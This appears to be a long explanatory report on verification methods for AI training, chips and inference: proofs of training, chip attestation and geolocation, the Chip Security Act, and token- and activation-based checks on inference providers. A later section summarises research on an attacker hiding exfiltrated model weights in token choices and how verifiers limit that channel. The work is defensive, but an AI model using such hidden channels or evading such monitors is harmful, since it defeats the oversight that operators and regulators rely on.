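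If 1 percent of the 33.6 million numbers are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 samples miss them is about 10⁻²⁰.

To catch cheating, the verifier must also challenge at least one false step. If it challenges 1,000 of 100,000 steps at random, it will almost certainly catch a trainer that falsified 1 percent of them, but it has only about a 1 percent chance of catching a single false step. Random challenges are acceptable for enforcing a compute limit, because hiding a meaningful amount of compute takes many false steps. They protect much less well against someone who wants to train on a few forbidden documents.

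The third kind of proof enforces a promise made before training, such as a limit on total compute. Each step proof adds that step's FLOP to a running total and checks the sum against the limit. If Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100,000 steps, each step would add 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the trainer could produce valid proofs for only about the first 26,300 steps. The trainer can make similar promises about the type of training, or about the share of documents that a public classifier flags.

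A trainer might try to keep the total down by declaring too little. A model larger than the declared one would not match the committed weights or the later hashes, and extra steps would show up as extra exchanges on the network. For undeclared data, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a formula. If the trainer used α times as much data as it declared, then *Q* random checks of the training inputs find some of it with probability

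1 − α^(−*Q*).

The provider in the earlier example used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but declared 9.5 × 10²⁴. If it hid data to do this, α is about 1.26, and 20 checks would catch it with 99 percent probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all the proofs needed for a compute limit would cost between $15,000 and $25,000.

### Measured and estimated costs

Only part of the cost of this design rests on measurement:

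| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from repeatable arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program |
| Storage for 100 steps, weights only | 81 TB | Calculated from the size of the model |
| Total overhead for the trainer, 405 billion parameters | about 2–10% | Estimate |
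| Producing the proofs, in a mixed set of 10,610 challenges | about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million run | Estimate |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | Estimate |

In the measured tests, the slowdown grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6 percent at 2,048 tokens to 3.9 percent at 4,096 and 8.2 percent at 8,192. The estimate for a model with 405 billion parameters applies the same percentages to a far larger cluster. It also assumes a particular way of dividing the model among chips, which frontier developers usually combine with tensor parallelism, where several chips share each multiplication. The existing ways of making tensor parallelism repeatable cut the bandwidth between those chips by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this could make each step 6 to 10 percent longer, though they expect a purpose-built program to remove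 most of that slowdown.

The cost of proofs is less certain because it depends on an assumed speed of a million constraints per second per chip, which the paper says may be optimistic. At that speed, proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost around $14,000.

That price is for a batch of 2,048 tokens. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B in 100,000 steps, each step would have processed about 156 million tokens, so proving all the work in a real step could cost far more.

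### Why the estimates are so far apart

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues (2025) put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at a factor of about 500,000. Taken literally, that would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. The new design would add a single-digit percentage, but the two figures are for different products.

The higher one describes the established kind of proof, in which the trainer converts the whole computation into a form that suits the proof system and proves all of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept it as a fair description of those methods. Their own design differs in several ways:

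- The trainer proves a random sample of the calculations and leaves most steps unproved.
- It repeats the challenged work on ordinary chips, outside the proof, and proves only that the sampled results are right.
- The constraints follow the chips' own rounding rules, so there is no need to convert the model to other arithmetic.
- The verifier relies on a network device and unpredictable challenges as well as on cryptography.

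Most of the saving comes from sampling. At $14,000 each, full-step proofs for all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, even though each proof checks only a sample of the multiplications. The $326,000 estimate includes only ten full-step proofs. The other challenges cover at most six layers, and most cover a single operation.

Proving a sample may be enough to deter a covert adversary, but the design does not cut the computation needed for the older kind of proof by a factor of 100,000. A better guide for proofs that cover every operation is the overhead of a VeriLoRA step, which is about 1,000-fold, and that figure is for light fine-tuning.

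### What the design leaves out

The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token. The model selects the sub-networks for each token as it runs, so the trainer would have to commit to these selections at every step and prove that they followed the declared rule.

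Reinforcement learning is also outside the design. To cover it, the trainer would have to commit to the scoring method and to the random seeds used to generate the model's attempts, so that the trainer could reproduce those attempts exactly. If another AI model does the scoring, that model's training needs its own proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can mark the answers.

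A trainer can commit to human ratings as data, but the proof would not show that people gave them. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study AI outputs that depend on outside answers such as human judgement. They prove, in a standard cryptographic model, that no zero-knowledge method can cover all such computations, but that one can if every outside answer is digitally signed. Their result isn't about training, but it suggests that raters would need to sign their ratings.

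The design also doesn't cover training spread over several data centres, which is increasingly common. Hardware faults are another open problem, because a run of this size might have 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting a fault. Such an error could cause an honest trainer to fail a challenge, or give a dishonest trainer an excuse for a falsified result.

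No one else seems to have published a test of the complete design so far. In a November 2026 review, Xia and colleagues still describe the computing resources needed to produce proofs as the main obstacle to verifiable AI. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be producing a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full weight-adjustment calculation in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has done. Their target is a model with a million parameters, about 1/400,000 the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and they would have to redesign the protocol if that turned out to be impossible.

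## Statements signed by the AI chips themselves

A valid proof of training can describe work that a cluster never did, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add a device that records network traffic. The AI chips could also supply outside evidence through remote attestation, in which a chip reports its identity and software and signs the report with a secret key that its owner should be unable to read. The owner is still the prover because it has to answer for the chip, but the manufacturer vouches for the evidence.

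Engineers developed attestation for more ordinary purposes. A hospital's computer, for example, might send patient records to another machine only after that machine has shown that its software is intact.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia rents out Nvidia chips, and American export officials want to confirm that one of them is genuine and runs unaltered firmware. The procedure would go roughly like this:

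1. In the factory, Nvidia gives the chip a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Only the private key can produce the chip's signature, but anyone can check it with the public key.
2. When the chip starts, a small program in read-only memory loads the next program and checks Nvidia's signature on it. If the signature is missing or wrong, the chip refuses to run that program. This is secure boot.
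3. The first program also hashes the second before handing over control, and the second does the same to the third. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
4. Whoever is doing the check sends the chip a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
5. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together.
6. The checker confirms that Nvidia certified the key, that the signature is valid, and that the nonce is the one it just sent. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that Nvidia recorded when it built the approved firmware.

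Secure boot and measurement overlap, but measurement can catch some firmware that secure boot allows. For example, an owner might install an old version with a known security hole. Secure boot may let it run because Nvidia signed it when it was new, but its hash will not match the current reference value. The nonce stops the owner from changing the firmware and then resending a good report recorded before the change.

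An earlier program hashes each later one and either signs the hash or stores it where later programs can't change it, so altered firmware cannot pass off the original firmware's hash as its own. Nothing hashes the first program, so manufacturers put it in memory that is hard to rewrite, and the checker has to trust them about what it does.

Nvidia already sells chips that sign such statements. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence service uses software on the customer's servers to collect signed measurements from each chip and send them to Nvidia, which returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

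### Who vouches and who relies

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give names to the parties involved. Their document is RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols, though it has only "informational" status and is not itself a standard. In the Malaysian example, the roles would fall as follows:

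| Role in RFC 9334 | Contribution | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Signed measurements | The chip |
| Endorser | A statement that this kind of chip measures and signs reliably | Nvidia |
| Reference value provider | Hashes of approved firmware | Nvidia |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the other two and issues a result | Nvidia's attestation service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do about the result | The export officials |

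"Verifier" has a narrower meaning here than in arms control, where the verifier would also be the relying party. The export officials could run the comparison themselves, but they would still depend on Nvidia for the endorsement and the reference values.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the result to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the attester receives a signed result and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its own choice. A government checking a rival would want the background-check model, since it has no reason to accept a result signed by the rival's own company.

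A training cluster needs many such reports. Birkholz and colleagues describe a "composite device", in which one component collects the evidence from all the others and passes it on. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B this way, the combined report would have had to cover 16,384 AI chips and the ordinary processors that direct them. Those processors often come from a different manufacturer than the AI chips. Intel offers a service that takes combined evidence from both kinds of chip, checks the processor's part and sends the AI chip's part to Nvidia. The relying party therefore has to trust both companies.

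### From firmware to workload

A passed check shows that a chip with a certified key started up with approved firmware, but the same firmware runs whether the chip is training a forbidden model, answering customers or simulating the weather.

A signed statement also describes only one moment. An owner that could swap the firmware between daily checks would have most of a day to use the chip unobserved. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to show that the approved firmware stayed in place, including checks at random moments and a hardware counter that records any time the chip runs without that firmware. If random checks came once an hour on average, an owner that ran the chip without the approved firmware for three hours would have about a 5 percent chance of avoiding them all.

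To learn what the chip computed, the verifier needs firmware that records it. Baker and colleagues outline a system of workload certificates, in which the chips sign statements such as "this code and this data produced these weights". When loading a job, the owner declares whether it is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the weights and the data. The firmware and operating system then check the declaration against what the chips do. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, so the numbers they exchange to do this should be the declared weights.

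The system has to look inside the cluster because the cluster's inputs and outputs may be misleading. A model can generate its own training data inside the cluster, and an owner could disguise forbidden weights as a harmless output. Recognising weights and data that the owner has deliberately obscured is an unsolved problem. A limited version of the certificates already exists as open-source software.

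An owner might also withhold a certificate. Each chip could therefore count the certificates it has issued and keep the count in storage that only the approved firmware can change. If the count is 412 and the owner hands over only 411 certificates, one is missing. The chip signs the count together with a nonce, so the owner cannot present an old total. Chips in the same cluster would also have to check one another. Otherwise, a few chips without the system could join a job and leave no record.

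Baker and colleagues also describe a stricter use of the same features, in which a chip refuses to run forbidden jobs, or slows down unless the verifier regularly confirms that its certificates are in order. It would enforce the rules even in a hidden data centre, but whoever issues the confirmations could also shut down a country's AI industry. Nvidia has campaigned against this kind of control, saying in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the verifier see the confirmations without being able to refuse them.

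### Testing a model without seeing it

Attestation can also help two parties that don't want to show each other their secrets. Suppose a government institute wants to test a company's unreleased model with dangerous questions about biological weapons. The institute doesn't want to hand over the questions, nor the company the model's weights.

With confidential computing, both sides first agree on a testing program and inspect its code. Each then encrypts its own material. A protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, attests that it is running the agreed program. The two sides release their decryption keys to it only after this attestation. The program then runs the test, and the hardware signs the result.

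The institute's questions might still reveal part of the company's model. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the program's output to a pass or a fail, as Shavit's trusted cluster does.

The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. According to Baker and colleagues, the pilot used existing confidential-computing hardware to run safety evaluations. The participants were cooperating, so the pilot is weak evidence about what would happen if one of them attacked the hardware.

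Even a test that is run faithfully covers only the model the company chose to load. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes checking that the code and weights in the protected area match those used in training or deployment. For the weights, a workload certificate containing the hash of those used in training or deployment could supply the value to compare against.

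### Locating a chip by its replies

Export controls raise the question of where a chip is, which is simpler than the question of which model it is running. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved many of them there through other countries. The prover here is a foreign buyer that claims its chips are still where the seller shipped them.

A chip doesn't need a satellite receiver to support that claim. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures the time *t* that this took. No signal travels faster than light, at *c* ≈ 300,000 kilometres a second, so the distance between them is at most

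*d* = *c* × *t* / 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive early. A relay station near the server would not help the owner, because the random number would still have to travel to the chip to be signed and the signed reply would have to travel back.

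Suppose the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer, and a reply within 10 milliseconds rules that city out. An owner who reports a chip's location truthfully may find it harder to prove. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, a round trip of 2 milliseconds at the speed of light. But light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance, so a reply that took 8 milliseconds would show only that the chip was within 1,200 kilometres of the server.

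With several servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. It is still hard to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so even a one-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not prove that a chip was in Vietnam.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an advantage of this method is that it reveals only a chip's general location and needs no inspector on site. The method's main weakness is that the owner might extract the chip's key. A computer in the approved country could then answer as if it were the chip, and the timing would show that computer's location instead of the chip's.

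### The location software on offer

Nvidia's location software is less demanding than this. It estimates a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report, compares the software's accuracy to guessing a computer's location from its internet address. The light-speed calculation is better evidence against an owner who lies, because it gives a maximum distance to the chip rather than a probable location.

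When Nvidia introduced its monitoring software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, points out that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, since an operator with smuggled chips could decline to install it.

Nvidia has since begun to require it. In November 2026, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*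 reports that customers are to use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* counts worldwide. The company will also continue to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that fail to comply. Nvidia also has not said when the requirement starts or how the location checks in an audit will work, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

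A chip's location does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will still pass every location check. The US Commerce Department addressed remote access separately, in rules that took effect on 19 November.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or monitoring the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December 2026 the act received the last approval it needed for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

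The Chip Security Act might not require the chips to sign anything. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, and physical ones such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options also include "company attestations". These appear to be a company's own assurances rather than statements signed by the chips, so the evidence would again be self-reported.

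ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the March bill as light regulation. The bill recognised some existing business practices as security mechanisms and let the commerce secretary waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0.

Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that periodic inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The March text also gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to introduce the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill of May 2025. Within the same year, the department would have to make companies report any chip whose mechanism could not confirm that the chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations, including chips that showed signs of tampering.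 Like Shavit's presumption against missing records, this rule makes it harder for an owner to excuse a missing confirmation by saying the chip is broken.

The industry disputes that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could of course meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. Timing a signed reply is certainly feasible, but it is much less certain that the chips can protect their keys from an owner who wants to forge a reply.

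### Who can rely on the chip's word

Birkholz and colleagues note that some verifiers trust only devices on their own premises, because a chip's owner has unlimited physical access to it. If every chip has its own key, an owner who steals one can forge statements from only that chip, and the verifier can revoke the key once it learns of the theft. A design flaw is more serious, because an owner could use it to extract one key after another.

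The security record so far is discouraging. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component in 2020, and that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Leading AI chips also lack a region devoted only to security, which experts they interviewed recommended. But security can improve. People commonly bypassed secure boot on iPhones in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

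The manufacturer may also have a stake in the result. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, is under investigation for suspected chip diversion, though Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The article says Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. Nvidia profited from selling the chips it was vouching for, although American officials may have good reasons to believe it.

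Between rival states, it matters even more which side the manufacturer is on:

| Prover and its chips | Relying party | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud company with Nvidia chips | United States | The owner may extract keys, or not enrol |
| China with Nvidia chips | United States | China has the chips in its hands, and fears a backdoor |
| United States with Nvidia chips | China | The manufacturer is under the prover's jurisdiction |
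| China with Huawei chips | United States | The manufacturer is under the prover's jurisdiction |

The fear in the second row is real. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against building tracking features into its chips. In the last two rows, the manufacturer could secretly copy the device keys, certify a false key or supply reference values for doctored firmware, and every signature would still pass verification.

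Baker and colleagues list ways to reduce this dependence. The two sides could produce the reference values together by running an approved start-up in a protected environment. The verifier could cancel the manufacturer's authority to sign firmware updates. It could also take a random sample of chips, remove their layers one by one and scan each with an electron microscope. This would show whether the chips match the disclosed design, but engineers would still have to search that design for backdoors. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys each sampled chip.

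### A separate security processor

Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) place a small secure processor beside the AI chip to monitor or control it, so the AI chip does not have to report on itself. The processor could, for example, save weight snapshots or determine which other chips the AI chip may connect to.

An enclosure protects both from the owner. A tamper-evident enclosure shows damage that an inspector can later find, which may be enough to deter a covert adversary. FlexHEG proposals add an enclosure that might destroy the AI chip when it detects tampering. This protects the keys even if no inspector visits, but false alarms become expensive. If one enclosure in 10,000 destroyed its chip by mistake each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose ten a year, worth about $300,000 at $30,000 each.

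The secure processor does not need the latest manufacturing technology, so the two sides have more choice about who makes it. Both sides still have to trust the processor, which Cankaya's design does not require.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in research grants for FlexHEGs in 2024, about the price of 137 H100s, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware mechanisms of all kinds. In 2025, they listed designing and manufacturing suitable tamper-proof enclosures as unfinished work.

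## How an inference provider shows which model it ran

Attestation depends on a secret key inside the chip. Text from an AI model can also serve as evidence, because anyone with the same model can recompute it. The prover here is an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. It claims that an output came from the model, input and settings it declared. The verifier may be a customer, a regulator, or the developer that owns the model.

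Providers have a commercial reason to cheat. Quantising a model, such as by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, makes it cheaper to run and slightly worse, and most customers would not notice. A provider might also substitute a smaller model or add hidden instructions to the prompt.

To an outsider, a provider's honest mistake can look the same as cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the model from choosing the most likely words and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

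### What the provider has to keep

To let someone check an answer later, the provider needs to keep or reveal:

- a commitment to the weights, such as a hash of the file that contains them;
- the whole prompt, including any instructions the customer did not write;
- the output, token by token;
- the settings, such as the number format and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words;
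- the random seed that determined those chance choices;
- in some schemes, a compressed fingerprint of the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to each token.

The customer can choose the seed when sending the request, so that the provider cannot pick one afterwards to suit the text. The verifier also needs the model's weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model. If the weights are secret, the check has to take place at the developer or in something like Shavit's trusted cluster.

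### Why honest answers differ

As in training, rounding makes the result depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. That order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many customers' requests the chip is processing together, which varies from moment to moment in a busy data centre. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can also affect which sub-networks process a token.

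Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers. Software that fixes the order of additions can remove this variation on one type of chip. The verifier can then demand an exact match, which is the aim of *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. As long as providers use different chips and programs, the verifier needs to allow some difference between its results and the provider's.

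The verifier also has to keep one small difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison. If it generated its own answer and chose a different third word, everything after that word might differ too. It therefore feeds the provider's complete text into the model and calculates which token it would have chosen at each position. This takes a single pass, since the model can process all the tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues say that chips usually process text three to five times faster this way than when generating it.

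### One choice of token

For each possible next token, a model computes a score called a logit. Many inference programs then add a random number, multiplied by the temperature, and choose the token with the highest total:

total = logit + *T* × random number.

The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with the probability the model assigns it. The provider and the verifier can both compute these numbers from the seed.

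Suppose the text so far is "The sky over the harbour was", the temperature is 1, and the verifier calculates these values:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 12.10 | 0.31 | 12.41 |
| blue | 11.85 | 0.55 | 12.40 |
| dark | 10.40 | 1.10 | 11.50 |

The verifier would choose "grey", but the total for "grey" is only 0.01 higher than the total for "blue". Rounding on another chip could easily raise the logit of "blue" from 11.85 to 11.87, which would give "blue" the higher total. An honest provider's text could therefore contain "blue".

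If the word in the text is "dark", the margin is 0.91. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly on an H200, a newer chip than the H100, only about one token in 1,000 had a margin above 0.12. With the weights quantised to 4 bits, more than one in 100 had a margin above 0.91. A margin as large as that of "dark" is therefore at least ten times as likely with the quantised model as with the honest one.

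A check without the seed would not flag "dark", because a model with these logits should output it about 9 percent of the time. Such checks are easier to set up, but Karvonen and colleagues found that a provider could defeat a simple one with little effort.

One suspicious token is weak evidence, because about 100 in a million honest tokens from the same model would have margins above 1.93. The verifier has to average over many tokens, and it usually caps the largest margins so that a few outliers do not dominate the average.

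### Setting the tolerance

The verifier measures how much honest results vary by running the declared model on hardware it trusts, in every configuration it would accept, and recording the margins. It can then flag any provider whose average margin exceeds that of, say, 99 percent of honest batches.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this method, Token-DiFR, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They used A100 and H200 chips and collected up to about 800,000 output tokens for each configuration. The following scores are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, and cover only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. A score of 1 means the test separates honest and dishonest batches perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

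| What the provider changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored context in 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The stored context is what the model keeps in memory about earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. The headline figure for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 with 300 tokens, covers thresholds that would produce far more false alarms.

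Small changes take many tokens to detect because a slightly altered model usually produces the same tokens as the original. Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights matched the verifier's model on 92 percent of tokens, compared with 99 percent for honest runs. That is about 24 mismatches in 300 tokens instead of three. The verifier could detect the change in temperature within a few thousand tokens when it used the same type of chip and software as the provider.

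The verifier partly decides what counts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different inference program, the average margin was 0.06, higher than the 0.05 they measured for the 4-bit version. They left these runs out of their main comparison. A provider that used that program in good faith could have failed the check. But accepting the program would have widened the tolerance enough to hide some real violations. The provider and verifier therefore need to agree on acceptable software in advance.

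Token-DiFR costs the provider nothing beyond keeping the records. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 10,000 costs the verifier a few cents.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues also checked five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice and the need for a seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, which are the versions the companies advertised. The other three services diverged more. Two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference, so the result doesn't show cheating. A dishonest provider could also handle temperature-zero requests more carefully than others.

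The method does not yet cover speculative decoding, which many providers use to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Karvonen and colleagues outline how a verifier could check text generated this way, but they have not tested the approach.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

Activations contain much more information than a choice of word, so a verifier that can compare them needs far fewer tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs smaller numbers more. The provider encodes the values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the size of the complete activations for all 32 tokens. A million tokens need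 about 8 megabytes.

A computer stores each activation as a scale (the exponent) and a string of digits. The verifier recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 have a different exponent from the provider's. It accepts up to 38 mismatches if the digits of the remaining activations are close.

Ong and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts on three models with eight to ten billion parameters, using A100 and RTX 4090 chips. Honest runs produced at most 28 mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and substituting another model produced at least 125. Creating the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. They calculate that zkLLM, the zero-knowledge system, would take about 23 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens.

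The researchers report 100 percent accuracy. This probably overstates the method's reliability, because they chose the thresholds after examining the same results. They also warn that 8-bit and 16-bit inference are hard to tell apart unless both sides use the same setup.

Activation-DiFR, a similar method from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides know and keeps only a few numbers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it needed only four tokens to separate 4-bit inference from honest inference perfectly, with false alarms below 1 percent. It needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

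Either kind of fingerprint shows only that someone ran the text through the declared model, not that the model chose the words. A provider could get the text from a cheaper source and then run it through the declared model to produce matching fingerprints, though this extra step would remove some of the savings. Checking the seed and the tokens does show whether the declared model chose the words, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

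TOPLOC is already in use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using it in reinforcement learning, where untrusted outside computers generated the model's attempts. The organisers audited random batches, paid for valid ones and penalised invalid ones. They say an audit can be up to 100 times faster than the original work, so checking a tenth of the batches could take as little as 0.1 percent of the generation time. Such checks could also help with the gap that reinforcement learning leaves in training records, by showing which model generated the training data.

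### When the server itself may be compromised

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a prover that belongs to the same company as the verifier. A developer wants its own inference server to show that it is answering customers normally. The developer assumes that an attacker fully controls the server and may try to smuggle out the model's weights inside ordinary-looking answers.

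The tolerance also lets an attacker hide information, but only in the choices that the verifier would accept. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a free choice can carry about 17 bits. If the seed leaves only two acceptable tokens, the choice carries at most one bit, and if it leaves one, the choice carries none.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they reduced the information an undetected attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a system that sends out about one terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. By then the developer might have replaced the model.

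These results assume that:

- the log of prompts, answers and seeds is tamper-evident;
- the attacker cannot predict which answers the developer will check;
- the separate server that does the checking is honest;
- the answers are the only way for data to get out.

A developer might manage this in its own building. Between rival states, both the log and the checking server would be in dispute.

The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 percent in its abstract but as 0.01 percent in its list of contributions. A million honest items could produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

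Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If an honest provider faces a new test every day with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one within 100 days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same kind of theft with "anytime-valid" tests, which limit the total chance of a false alarm however often the verifier looks at the accumulating evidence.

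Even a correctly calibrated alarm does not show what caused it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a mismatch could come from deliberate evasion, a random hardware error or faulty checking software. A cheater can blame a malfunction, but an agreement that treats every malfunction as cheating will soon collapse. The essay therefore calls for testing in advance to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them.

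### What correct answers leave out

Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips. It serves customers with the declared model on 60,000 of them and trains an undeclared model on the other 40,000. The verifier recomputes 10,000 randomly chosen answers and finds every one correct. The verifier would get the same result if the 40,000 chips were switched off.

The chips that serve customers may also have capacity to spare. Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 billion operations per token, two for each parameter. If eight H100s generate 8,000 tokens a second with it, they use about 14 percent of their arithmetic capacity. That isn't suspicious in itself, since chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. But a verifier can't tell from the answers whether the chips used the other 86 percent for something else.

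A verifier would need other evidence to fill this gap. It could use confidential computing to learn which program a chip loaded, capture the data centre's network traffic, or check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. A more speculative idea is to keep the chip's memory so full that it has no room for other work.

### Filling the memory

*notes on software based compute usage verification*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, develops this idea for a treaty that pauses AI development but lets countries keep using approved models. The prover is the owner of the chips and the verifier is an auditor. The owner must show that its chips did little over a set period besides one permitted computation, such as running Llama 3.3 70B.

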